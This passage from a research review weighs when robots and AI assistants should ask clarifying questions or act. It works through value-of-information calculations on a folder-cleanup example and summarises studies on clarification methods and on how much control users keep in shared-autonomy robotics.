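Six open vision-language models didn't behave this way. A fourfold change in the penalty for asking a question did not change how often they asked, and their stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. In three of the tested combinations of model and failure type, moving "cannot be determined" from the end of the answer list to the beginning cut its use from 78–100% to 0–6%. The models had 7 to 16 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current ones, so the results may not apply to those. But they are a good reason not to use a model's stated confidence to decide when it should ask.

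A robot should also check its own sensors before it interrupts anyone. Classifiers trained on the arm's force readings could identify why it had dropped an object with 99% accuracy, while none trained on camera images exceeded 55%. When the researchers gave the force readings to six language models as text, four of the models diagnosed failures better than a rule that always guessed the most common cause.

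Over longer periods, a robot can also learn when its questions are useful. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a household robot that has twelve chances a day to help a person, over five or nine days. Each time, the robot guesses what the person is trying to do and which task would help, and it can ask about either before acting. At the end of each day, it uses feedback on how well it did to update its guesses and its rule for asking.

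To compare methods, He and colleagues divide accuracy by one plus the number of questions per opportunity. A robot that is right 60% of the time without asking scores 0.6. If it asked at every second opportunity, it would need 90% accuracy to score the same. Two learned rules, one based on reinforcement learning, combined high accuracy with relatively few questions. A version that relied on examples in the prompt was also accurate on tasks but asked more often than any other. With the learned rules, the robot often asked more when the situation was uncertain and less once its history with the person was informative.

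However, the person was simulated and always answered truthfully. Every question also carried the same penalty, so the results can't show whether a real person would still be willing to answer on the fifth day.

### Do people mind being asked?

Javdani and colleagues cited Guillory and Bilmes (2011) and Amershi and colleagues (2014) for their concern about treating users as an oracle. The later studies address that concern only in part, because they mostly measured time, accuracy and the number of questions. Asking selectively did well on those measures, unlike asking constantly. *Improved Inference of Human Intent by Combining Plan Recognition and Language Feedback* (Idrees, Yun and colleagues, 2023) tested a robot that follows someone through tasks such as making tea and checks what they have just done. It asked 68% fewer questions than a version that always asked. The version that always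 asked was 3% better at recognizing the goal and 7% better at predicting the person's next action. Extra questions therefore helped a little with a simulated user, but they did not improve accuracy when real people spoke to FETCH-POMDP's robot.

There is less evidence on how people felt. On average, Gopinath and Argall's participants gave 5 out of 7 when asked whether they liked using the modes the robot chose. After using the fetching robots, 6 of 16 people believed the robot understood phrases such as "to the left of the bowl". It didn't, but its questions made up for what it missed. This suggests that a well-timed question can make a robot seem more capable rather than more annoying. In KnowNo's food-sorting test, Ren and colleagues simulated the person's preferences, so the test can't show how anyone would react to a robot that needs help in 92% of trials.

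The number of questions is also a crude measure of the burden on people. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) cites work by Cakmak and Thomaz that found that the effort a robot's question demands depends on the kind of question, and that people prefer some kinds to others. The objection therefore applies to robots that ask about everything, but the evidence doesn't support a rule of never asking.

### Which methods need a body

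Moving the arm to a more revealing position has no direct counterpart in chat, where users can type whatever they like regardless of what the assistant has done. Code completion is closer, because a tool could end its suggestion just before two readings diverge, so that the programmer's next keystroke shows which one is right. A robot does the same when it chooses a control mode in which the user's next push will show what they want. The method requires frequent input through a narrow channel, which is not unique to robot arms.

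The methods that use words need only a belief about what the user wants and a question to ask. An assistant can name a file instead of pointing at it, and it can search the folder for clues before interrupting the user, just as a robot can check its force sensors first. Questions about attributes, such as a file's date, should be especially useful. If the folder holds forty drafts, asking "Delete this one?" could take forty replies, while "Do you still need anything from before the March release?" might settle most of them at once.

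KnowNo would need the least adaptation, since its planner is already a language model that reads a description of the scene. Collecting the calibration data would be the difficult part. For the folder, a developer would need several hundred clean-up requests from similar users, each with a record of what the user really wanted, and would still have to handle irreversible mistakes separately.

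## Weighing a question against an action

KnowNo uses the same cutoff whether or not the user can restore a deleted draft. An assistant can account for that difference by comparing what it expects to achieve if it acts now with what it expects to achieve if it asks first. Decision theorists call the expected improvement the value of information. Raiffa and Schlaifer used the idea in 1961 to decide whether an experiment is worth running, and an assistant can use it in the same way to decide whether to ask the user a question.

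### What an answer is worth

The value of information of a question q is

VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y) · max_a EU(a | y) − max_a EU(a)

where y is a possible answer, P(y) is its probability, and EU(a) is the expected value of an action a under the assistant's belief. For each possible answer, the assistant works out the best action it could take after hearing it, and averages the values of those actions. It then subtracts the value of the best action available now. It should ask only if the result is larger than the cost of asking.

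If the assistant updates its belief correctly, the expected value of the user's answer is never negative, because the assistant could always ignore it and do what it would have done without asking. A question can only be a mistake because it takes up the user's time and attention.

In the folder example, there is a 0.7 probability that the user wants the drafts deleted and a 0.3 probability that they want them archived. Doing what the user wants is worth 10, and archiving drafts that they wanted deleted is worth 8. Suppose that asking a question subtracts 1 and the answer always shows which one the user wants. A wrong deletion is still worth 8 if the user can undo it by sending one message, but −40 if there is no backup.

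| | One message restores the drafts | No backup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete now | **9.4** | −5 |
| Archive now | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Ask first | 9 | **9** |

When the drafts are easy to restore, deleting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. Knowing the answer would raise this to 10, so the answer is worth 0.6, which is less than the penalty for asking. The assistant should delete the drafts and let the user object.

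Without a backup, the best immediate action is archiving, with a value of 8.6. The answer is then worth 1.4, and the assistant should ask. If the penalty for asking were more than 1.4, perhaps because the user is in a meeting, the assistant should archive the drafts without asking.

### Why one threshold can't serve both cases

The assistant is equally confident in both columns of the table, but the best action differs. Let p be the probability that the user wants the drafts deleted. If one message can restore them, deleting is worth 10p + 8(1 − p), which is more than the 9 for asking whenever p is above 0.5. Without a backup, deleting is worth 10p − 40(1 − p), which is more than 9 only when p is above 0.98.

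A fixed confidence threshold of 0.8 causes two kinds of mistake. When the assistant is 70% sure, it asks about drafts that the user could easily restore, which loses 0.4 points. When it is 85% sure, it deletes drafts that have no backup, for an expected value of 2.5 instead of 9. A threshold of 0.98 would prevent the second mistake, but the assistant would then ask about restorable drafts even when it was 95% sure.

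The designer needs only a rough estimate of how bad a lost draft is. If the loss were −80 instead of −40, the threshold for deleting would rise only from 0.98 to 0.99. The decision at 0.7 would stay the same, because the choice there is between asking and archiving. The penalty for asking matters more, since raising it from 1 to 1.5 changes the decision at 0.7.

*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) points out, however, that there is no obvious common scale for comparing an overly long answer, which wastes time, with breaking down the wrong door, which may be irreversible. In one of its experiments on how people make such choices, 125 participants imagined situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. Participants asked about the customer's taste more often when they didn't know it and the list of drinks was long. When the list was short,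 they tended to recite all of it.

In a second experiment, about 120 people rated how likely they were to act or to ask after a request such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. On a scale from 0 to 100, any doubt about which cabinet was meant raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but a third cabinet added nothing. When a mistake would be more serious, such as taking a sledgehammer to the wrong door, the rating rose by about 4 points. So people consider the consequences, at least in imagined situations, but doubt affected these ratings far more than the stakes did.

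### Information gain and value of information

Another common method is to choose questions by information gain, the expected reduction in the belief's entropy. This leaves out what the assistant will do with the answer. In the folder without a backup, learning the right reading at p = 0.5 removes a full bit of uncertainty and is worth 1 point. At p = 0.96, when the assistant is almost sure, it removes only 0.24 bits but is worth 1.92 points. The answer is worth more there because archiving and deleting have nearly the same expected value and both are well short of 10.

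An answer can also reduce uncertainty without being useful. Suppose the probability that the user wants the drafts deleted is 0.7, and the assistant asks whether they are more than a year old. "Yes" would raise the probability to 0.8, and "no" would lower it to 0.6. Both answers are equally likely, and on average they reduce the entropy slightly. But archiving is the better immediate action at all three probabilities, so the user's answer would not change what the assistant should do.

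*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds authorization to the things an answer can change. An answer has no positive information value unless it changes what the assistant believes, what it is permitted to do, or the value of its later actions. It may therefore be worthwhile for an agent to ask "May I delete these 34 files?" even when it has little doubt about the request.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information. The formula above reduces to information gain when the reward for each reading is the logarithm of the probability the assistant assigns to it. An assistant that maximizes information gain therefore behaves as if its only task were to be sure which reading is correct.

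### Asking more when more is at stake

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that applies the rule with a language model. The model assigns a probability to each possible goal and proposes a few questions, each with a fixed set of answers. It then predicts how a user with each goal would reply and re-estimates the probabilities of the goals for every possible reply. The program uses these numbers to calculate the value of each question, then subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. If the highest result is positive, the assistant asks that question.

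They tested it with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks:

- guessing an animal from a list of 100, for a reward of 1
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases, based on real conversations between doctors and patients, for a reward of 10
- predicting which of three flights a user would choose, given five earlier choices
- buying a product in a simulated online shop after the researchers had removed details such as size and colour from the request

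Dong and colleagues compared the value-of-information assistant with assistants that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, followed an instruction to ask when necessary, or asked until their stated confidence passed a threshold. They tried several settings for the fixed number and the threshold and used the best one in each comparison. This favored the alternatives, because a developer wouldn't know the best setting in advance. By their count, the value-of-information assistant matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

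In the flight task, GPT-4.1 asked 1.49 questions on average and did as well as an assistant that always asked four. It narrowly lost some comparisons, though. On a combined score for animals and diseases with a maximum of 20, GPT-4.1 reached 14.14 with a penalty of 0.01 per question, while an assistant that always asked the maximum number of questions reached 14.40. When the penalty rose to 0.05, the value-of-information assistant led by 9.07 to 8.30.

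Gemini's results at five prices show where the method stops working:

| Price per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | **8.64** | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | **7.72** | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | **5.01** | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | **2.28** |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | **0** |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the best alternative was never to ask. An assistant that has accurate probabilities and asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty can't do worse on average than one that never asks. The model therefore probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

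Two conversations show how the stakes affect when an assistant stops asking questions. In the animal game, the value-of-information assistant stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, although its confidence was only 55%. An assistant with a 90% threshold would have continued to question 17. In the medical case, confidence reached 90% after nine questions, when the leading diagnosis was still wrong. The value-of-information assistant estimated that another question was worth 0.70, far more than the 0.05 penalty for asking it, so it kept asking and reached the right diagnosis by question 13.

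Dong and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate a point, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur. In these tests, high stakes meant only a larger reward for a correct answer. A wrong diagnosis scored 0, the same as a wrong animal, so the tests didn't include harm like the loss of a draft.

### Corrections instead of questions

When one message can restore the drafts, the assistant can act first and learn from the user's reaction. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that earlier methods for deciding when to ask generally assume the conversation ends once the assistant acts. In their conversational assistance game, the user can reply with a correction, and their method, REVOIR, includes that possible correction in the value of acting.

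REVOIR starts from the weighted readings described earlier. It drafts a response and has a language model score it under each reading, which gives the immediate value of acting. It then adds the probability of a correction times the value of the second attempt that would follow, minus the effort of writing the correction. It approximates the probability of a correction as one minus the weight of the most likely reading.

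In the folder example, this probability would be 0.3. The 9.4 for deleting is 0.7 × 10 for a correct first attempt plus 0.3 × 8 for a repaired one.

To estimate the value of asking, REVOIR writes five candidate questions and simulates how a user would answer each one under each reading of the request. After each simulated answer, it updates the weights on the readings and drafts a new response. It asks the best question if doing so has a higher value than acting.

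The researchers tested this on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions, with a simulated user who had one meaning in mind. They compared it with REIGN, a version that maximizes information gain, and with ReAct, a standard method in which the model writes a thought before each action and decides for itself whether to ask. In one version of the test, the assistant's answer was final. In the other, the user could correct it.

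The table shows the results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Correctness runs from 0 to 1. "Short" and "long" refer to how many words the assistant and the user could write before a message incurred a penalty.

| Method | Questions (answer final) | Correctness | Questions (user can correct) | Corrections | Correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REVOIR, short | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |
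| REVOIR, long | 5.57 | 0.553 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 0.562 |
| REIGN, short | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |
| REIGN, long | 9.06 | 0.536 | 8.53 | 1.67 | 0.556 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |

REVOIR asked about half as many questions when the user could correct it. With the long limits, the total number of questions and corrections also fell, from 5.57 to 3.85. With the short limits, the total rose slightly, because the user's corrections outnumbered the questions REVOIR avoided. REIGN asked about as many questions as before, since the possibility of a later correction doesn't reduce its current uncertainty.

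REVOIR's main advantage is that it asks fewer questions, since the differences in correctness are small. Even an assistant that was given the right answer and only had to rephrase it scored 0.62, so there was little room for improvement. With the larger GPT-5.4-mini, REIGN was about as accurate as REVOIR when answers were final, but REIGN and a method that asked until it was confident enough both needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

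These tests also penalized interruptions very little. With the short limits, the assistant could write 100 words and the user 50 before either message was penalized, so an ordinary question carried no penalty. In a separate analysis of the results, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtracted a penalty for every question and correction, and REVOIR still scored highest for most penalty sizes.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better by answering directly than with any of the methods that ask questions, except at its lowest reasoning setting. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it named actors from five versions. The scoring didn't penalize length, so an answer that covered several readings could gain as much as a question would, without the drawbacks of asking.

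### Will the user notice?

A correction can replace a question only if the user notices the mistake in time. Suppose the drafts can be restored for a week, and the user notices a wrong deletion within that week with probability r. A wrong deletion is then worth 8r − 40(1 − r) on average, and deleting at p = 0.7 is worth 14.4r − 5. Asking is worth 9, so deleting is better only if r is above 0.97.

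A check by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggests that real users miss some mistakes. Nine people read conversations from the experiment, imagined they had asked the question, and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 conversations, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. In six cases, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant.

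The simulated user always checked the answer against the intended meaning, which a person in a hurry may not do. The experiment therefore probably overstates how reliable corrections are, at least for mistakes that are hard to notice.

### Two questions about breakfast

The second test of REVOIR was ADAPT, a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. The assistant has to prepare a breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the percentage of preferences that the result satisfies. These are the results for users whose preferences the assistant had not seen before:

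| Method | Preferences met | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Model trained to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, whole profiles, no examples | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |

The "examples" are other users' preference profiles, which REVOIR received in its prompt. For users whose own profile was among them, REVOIR met 58.8% of preferences, compared with 44.1% for the trained model. Overall, it met 56–59% of preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as the trained model.

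All three REVOIR rows used the same decision rule and roughly the same number of questions. Without examples, the difference in performance came from how the assistant represented its belief. In the weaker version, it kept six complete profiles and weighted them. Ten yes-or-no preferences allow 1,024 profiles, so six are unlikely to include the right one. In the better version, it kept a separate probability for each preference, so a question about milk could change the probability for milk without changing the others.

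The comparison with the assistant that always asked also suggests that choosing when to ask only partly explains REVOIR's success, because twenty extra answers shouldn't harm an assistant that uses them well. REVOIR probably gained as much from organizing what it had learned and planning with it.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning lets a model do this weighing without a special method. They ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. At every level above "low", it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. They saw similar trends in other reasoning models. They attribute this to the models using the extra reasoning to compose a better answer, not to consider whether more information would help.

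*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Some of the test questions were school mathematics problems missing a number needed to solve them. The models had identified what was missing by about a quarter of the way through their reasoning, but they kept going and often answered anyway. Across six pairs of fairly small models (4 to 32 billion parameters), the versions trained for reasoning were worse than the ordinary versions at recognizing when not to answer.

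Leading models also ask too few questions, even at high reasoning effort. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested eleven models as search agents, at the highest reasoning effort where a model offered a choice. The 211 search tasks contained 463 ambiguities, about 2.2 each, but the agents asked between 0.07 and 0.84 questions per task. They often kept searching instead, even though more searching can't reveal which of two films a user had in mind, and this did worse than guessing.

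Adding a reminder to the prompt that the request might be ambiguous raised the share of correct final answers from 28.6% to 33.7%, averaged over ten models. The models could therefore ask more than they did by default, but the reminder didn't indicate which questions would be useful.

### Real people and useful questions

Both REVOIR and the assistant by Dong and colleagues got their answers from simulated users or stored data. Simulated users tend to be easy to work with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer-service agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, which volunteered all the relevant information and tolerated the agents' errors. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were also about twice as likely as real ones to use polite phrases like "please" and "thank you".

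Real people may also give an answer that doesn't resolve the ambiguity. If the owner of the folder replies "whatever you think is right" 20% of the time, the value of asking falls from 1.4 to 1.12, only just above the penalty of 1 for asking. At 30%, it falls to 0.98, and the assistant should archive the drafts instead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with replies like these in 20% of cases, without setting it up to account for them. When answers were final, it still had the highest correctness of the methods they compared.

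Even an attentive user won't know the answer to some questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied coding agents and found that extra questions often didn't improve the result or made it worse, partly because they added irrelevant information. A model trained to consider both a question's relevance and whether the user could answer it matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

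The best evidence from real users comes from M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They use the same value-of-information formula and illustrate it with a request for a picture of a family at breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, asking about the table is more useful than asking about the food. They trained a small model to ask questions that would recover as many missing details as possible.

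Seventy-six people then tried to recreate photographs by describing them to an image generator and answering the model's questions. With the trained model, they answered 2.81 questions per picture instead of 4.90 with the untrained one, and the pictures came closer to the photographs. They also finished in about 440 seconds instead of 534. But the questions were about 21 words longer and the answers 17 words longer, so the conversations contained more text overall.

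This shows that a model can learn to ask more valuable questions and that real people benefit. It doesn't test the choice between asking and acting, because the model asked a question at every turn and the participants decided when to stop. They could also look at the photograph the whole time, whereas someone who wants a tidy folder may not know exactly what result they want.

### When the probabilities are wrong

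The calculation begins with a list of possible readings of the request, and if the list has only one entry, asking a question has no value. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested deep research agents, which search many sources and write a report, on requests that lacked important details. Every agent most often went ahead without any sign of having noticed the gaps. When an agent did notice, it usually stated an assumption and continued.

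Even with a complete list, errors in the probabilities can lead to harmful decisions, and overconfidence is the more dangerous error when an action is irreversible. Suppose the right probability for deletion is 0.7 but the model assigns 0.99. With no backup of the drafts, the assistant will delete them because it calculates an expected value of 9.5, when the correct value is −5. If the model assigns 0.6 instead, the assistant asks, as it should, and the error does no harm.

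Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where the stakes were higher. On CondAmbigQA, REVOIR's weights come from scores between 0 and 10 for how well each reading fits the conversation. Even if one of two readings scores 10, its weight reaches 0.98 only if the other scores about 0.2 or less. REVOIR is therefore cautious as long as the model rarely gives scores near zero. If the model gives many such scores, the assistant will often seem certain when it isn't.

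### Looking past the next question

Both methods consider only one question at a time, so a useful pair of questions can look worthless. Suppose deleting the drafts is right only if an audit has finished and no colleague still needs them. Each condition independently holds with probability 0.8, so deletion is right with probability 0.64. The values are the same as before, with no backup, and archiving immediately is worth 8.72.

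If the assistant asks only about the audit and learns that the audit has finished, the probability of deletion rises to 0.8. Archiving is still better, so the answer doesn't change the assistant's choice and the question has no value. The same is true of the question about colleagues. But the two answers together would raise the value to 10, a gain of 1.28. If each question reduces the value by 0.5, asking both is worthwhile, but an assistant that looks only one step ahead asks neither. In a conversation, it could ask both in one message if it thinks to combine them.

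REVOIR also asks all its questions before it starts work in the kitchen, and then carries out the whole plan. An assistant that does the same can't start with the work that every reading of the request requires, and it can't use what it finds along the way.

The same formula could cover such work, because looking through the folder is also a way to get information. Suppose the assistant has a 30% chance of finding a note that settles whether to delete the drafts, and looking reduces the value of the outcome by 0.05. If it finds no note, it is as unsure as before and asks. Looking first is then worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 9 − 0.05 = 9.25, compared with 9 for asking at once. The calculation is easy for one folder and one note, but nobody has yet shown how to do it fast enough for an agent that could open any of several hundred files before asking any of several questions.

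## How much control to leave with the user

An agent that has decided to archive the drafts still has to choose which files count as drafts and what to do about links that break when those files move. The user could make these choices, approve the agent's choices as they come up, or find out about them afterwards. Roboticists have run experiments on how much of this kind of control people want to keep.

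### Two velocities have an average, but two texts don't

Linear blending gives the robot's command a weight of α and the user's a weight of 1 − α. Suppose the user's command is to move forward at 10 cm per second and the robot's is to move left at the same speed. With α at 0.25, the arm moves forward at 7.5 cm per second and left at 2.5 cm per second. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) still describes linear blending as a common starting point.

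A robot can average its velocity command with the user's because the result is another velocity, but it may be a bad one. If the user and the robot steer around opposite sides of an obstacle, for example, the average can point at the obstacle. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, attributes this problem to the program choosing its single best path before mixing in the user's command. If the program kept several good paths available, it could choose the one closest to what the user is doing.

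With text, there is usually no option between the user's choice and the agent's. For example, no command is halfway between moving the drafts, as the user wants, and deleting them, as the agent proposes. A program can average the probabilities of the next word, but it still has to write one word. Counting edits doesn't give a value for α either, because changing "archive" to "delete" in a hundred-word plan replaces only 1% of the text but changes most of what the plan does.

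Robots can also share control by dividing the task with the user instead of averaging. *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016) describes systems in which the user picks the goal and the robot works out the movements, and wheelchairs on which the user sets the speed while the program steers. These arrangements carry over to language much better than averaging does. For example, a user can decide which files to keep and leave the folder names to the agent.

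The usual controls in language assistants divide decisions in this way:

| Control | When the user acts | What the user decides | Closest robot counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept, edit or reject a suggestion | After each suggestion | The exact words or code | Adjusting a grasp before closing the hand |
| Approve a plan | Once, before the work starts | The reading of the request and the main steps | Choosing the object |
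| Approve each action | Before every action | Whether a single step goes ahead | Confirming each skill with a key |
| Interrupt | While the agent works | When to stop or redirect it | Pushing against the robot |
| Undo | Afterwards | Whether the result stays | Moving the arm back |

A joystick user exercises control just by steering, but with most of the controls in the table, the user first has to notice that something needs changing.

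The kind of control an experiment measures also matters. A user can feel in control, be able to change what happens, or get the result they wanted, each without the others. *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* (Kronhardt, Pascher and Gerken, 2023) cites interviews with three people who used a robot arm every day. Although they could control every movement of the arm, they had given up using it for basic tasks such as eating because they had to switch control modes so often, and they relied on caregivers instead.

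### Less effort without more satisfaction

In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), ten people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks. One group steered the arm manually, with separate commands for moving and turning the gripper. The other group clicked on an object in a camera picture, and the robot fetched it. By the end, both groups took about the same time, partly because the manual group improved a lot with practice. The automatic mode required significantly less effort, but its users weren't correspondingly more satisfied.

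*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010), an earlier report on the study, gives the scores from a questionnaire about how the device affected people's sense of competence, adaptability and self-esteem. On a scale from −3 to 3, the manual group averaged 2.19 and the automatic group 2.00. With so few people, a difference of that size could easily be chance, and the automatic group scored higher on self-esteem. The study therefore doesn't show that people prefer manual control. The researchers had expected the group with less work to be happier but found no sign of it. In interviews, participants said they could benefit from the robot's autonomy, but those who steered manually liked being in charge.

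In the automatic group, people who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.90), while in the manual group the link was weak (−0.30). Kim and colleagues conclude that people tolerate their own poor performance better than the robot's. They estimate that the automatic mode satisfied people as much as the manual mode only when it performed close to its best. Correlations from ten people are unreliable, but if this one holds, an agent has to do a task better than its user would to leave the user equally satisfied.

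Each person in that study used only one mode. Gopinath, Jain and Argall let 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust the assistance themselves. Their system had three settings: the robot's confidence at which help begins, the confidence at which it stops increasing, and the highest value α can reach. If these are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6, a robot with a confidence of 0.5 uses an α of 0.3. When the user said "more", an operator lowered the first two settings and raised the third, at first by 0.1 each. In this example, that would raise α to 0.47.

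All 17 people had already tried the maximum assistance on offer. They completed 34 rounds of adjustment over two tasks. In 7 rounds, they settled on a level clearly slower than the maximum, and in 14 they chose one that required more switching between control modes. So people sometimes gave up speed for control, but in most rounds they gave up little speed.

In the second task, people started from the level of assistance they had chosen in the first. Those without injuries then reduced it, even though doing so made them slower, while those with injuries increased it. The most likely reason is that steering is more tiring for someone with a spinal cord injury, though four people are too few to be sure. This difference is a reason not to design for disabled users on the basis of tests with students.

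### One command for a whole meal

Feeding involves several decisions that people might want to make themselves or leave to a robot. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) tested a robot that lifts pieces of fruit to the user's mouth. In the low-autonomy version, the user chose how the fork picked up the fruit, when the robot brought it over, and at what angle. Three other versions each automated one of these decisions. Ten people with mobility impairments tried the robot in the laboratory, and eight others watched videos of it.

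Users showed no significant preference for any version. Automating one decision also didn't seem to reduce their effort, presumably because they still had to attend to the other two. Errors made a version less popular, but on average, people would have accepted the robot failing to pick up the food about 30% of the time.

People with more severe limitations gave higher ratings on questions about control, effort and daily use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people with milder limitations expected more of the robot. The questions covered all the versions, so the higher ratings don't show a wish for more autonomy.

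One participant, who has quadriplegia, disliked the step-by-step version and wanted to give "one command and then I want the robot to decide everything else", except for the speed, which this person wanted to control. The same participant said that "every little thing that I can do on my own" was very important. These wishes are compatible if "on my own" means without a caregiver, because the person then became more independent as the robot decided more.

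Kronhardt and colleagues describe Kim's results the opposite way, saying that people experience an autonomous robot as another outside agent they have to rely on. Both reactions seem plausible, and which one people have probably depends on what the robot replaces. Users gain control over the meal when the robot replaces a caregiver, but they lose some control over the arm when it replaces their joystick.

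### A dial that people rarely turned

*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on the feeling of control. Twenty-four people grasped a small can with α at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, without knowing the value. After each grasp, they rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm."

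Users' sense of agency fell as α rose. It also tended to be lower when the arm took a shorter path, with a correlation of 0.52 between path length and agency. A higher α both shortened the path and overrode the user's steering, so it could have produced the whole correlation even if shorter paths don't themselves reduce agency. In some trials with a high α, people still rated their agency above neutral.

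The robot had the correct target object, so a wrong guess about the goal can't explain the loss of agency. Collier and colleagues suggest that the loss comes from the angle between the direction the user pushes and the direction the arm moves. If the user pushes straight ahead and the robot's planned direction is 40 degrees to the left, the arm moves about 10 degrees off the user's course with α at 0.25, 20 degrees with α at 0.5, and the full 40 with α at 1. If the user pushes in the planned direction, the angle is zero at any α. If this explanation is right, a robot could give a lot of help without reducing the user's sense of agency, but it would need the user's preferred route as well as the goal. Some of Javdani and colleagues' participants fought the robot over the route.

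In the second part of the study, people could set α at any time with a dial, which started at 0.5 in each of the 192 trials. In two thirds of the trials, the person didn't turn it during the grasp, and only 15.6% of trials included a change large enough to notice. In 53.6% of trials the average setting was close to 0.5, in 20.3% it was around 1, and in 4.7% it was 0.

So people chose almost full assistance about four times as often as none, although full assistance had made them feel less in control. Feeling less in control evidently doesn't stop people from wanting help. The cluster around 0.5 is harder to interpret. Some people may have liked that level, and others may have found the dial too much trouble to adjust while steering, as Collier and colleagues suspect. Starting half the trials at 0.2 and half at 0.8 would have distinguished between these explanations. Until someone does that,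 a designer should assume many users will keep whatever level the product starts with.

The participants weren't recruited for having a disability, and the researchers told them that speed didn't matter. Both facts probably made control more attractive to them than it would be to someone who needs the arm for daily tasks.

### Showing the next steps

A robot can also change how people feel about its help without changing α, by showing them what it is about to do. In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (Brooks and Szafir, 2020), 27 people steered a robot arm while wearing augmented-reality headsets. One group saw no information about the robot's intentions, a second saw a sphere around the object the robot had inferred as the goal, and a third saw the sphere and a series of virtual grippers along the robot's planned path.

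| What people saw | Share of the movement without user input | Predictability (1–5) | Usability (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 33% | 2.22 | 63 |
| The goal | 39% | 2.26 | 65 |
| The goal and the path | 58% | 3.15 | 77 |

People found the robot more predictable and let it work alone for much longer when they could see both the goal and the path. Usability scores also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount. Showing the goal alone had no significant effect.

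The equivalent for a folder agent would be a list of the files it will change and what it will do to each. "I'll move these 34 files to Archive and leave the other six" lets users spot a file that shouldn't be on the list, while "I'll tidy up the old drafts" only states the goal, which most users already know. However, Brooks and Szafir measured how willingly people gave up control, not whether they did so at the right moments. A preview could also lead someone to trust a bad plan, as with the teacher who approved the aquarium tickets.

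### What programmers gain by handing over

Most of the evidence on language models comes from programmers. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people reported a significantly lower mental load with the coding agent than with Copilot, and felt more able to take on new kinds of work. They also had difficulty understanding the agent's output, but some of that may fade with practice, since none of them had used a coding agent before.

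The assistants being compared differed in ability as well as autonomy. The agent could run code and set up a programming environment, which accounted for much of the saved effort. A programmer might have been just as happy with an assistant that had the same abilities but asked permission at every step.

Other results are mixed. People liked Empower, which left the next decision to them, but they also preferred a full agent to a chatbot that left the coding to them. All of these results concern software, which users can run to see whether it works. An essay can't be tested this way, and its author may care about having written it.

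### Approvals, interruptions and questions

In Anthropic's analysis of people using Claude Code for their own real work, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent as they gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but someone who has switched off approvals can only step in by interrupting, so more interruptions don't prove closer attention. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. And because the product required approvals by default at the time, some of the increase in automatic approval comes from people finding a setting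 they had already wanted.

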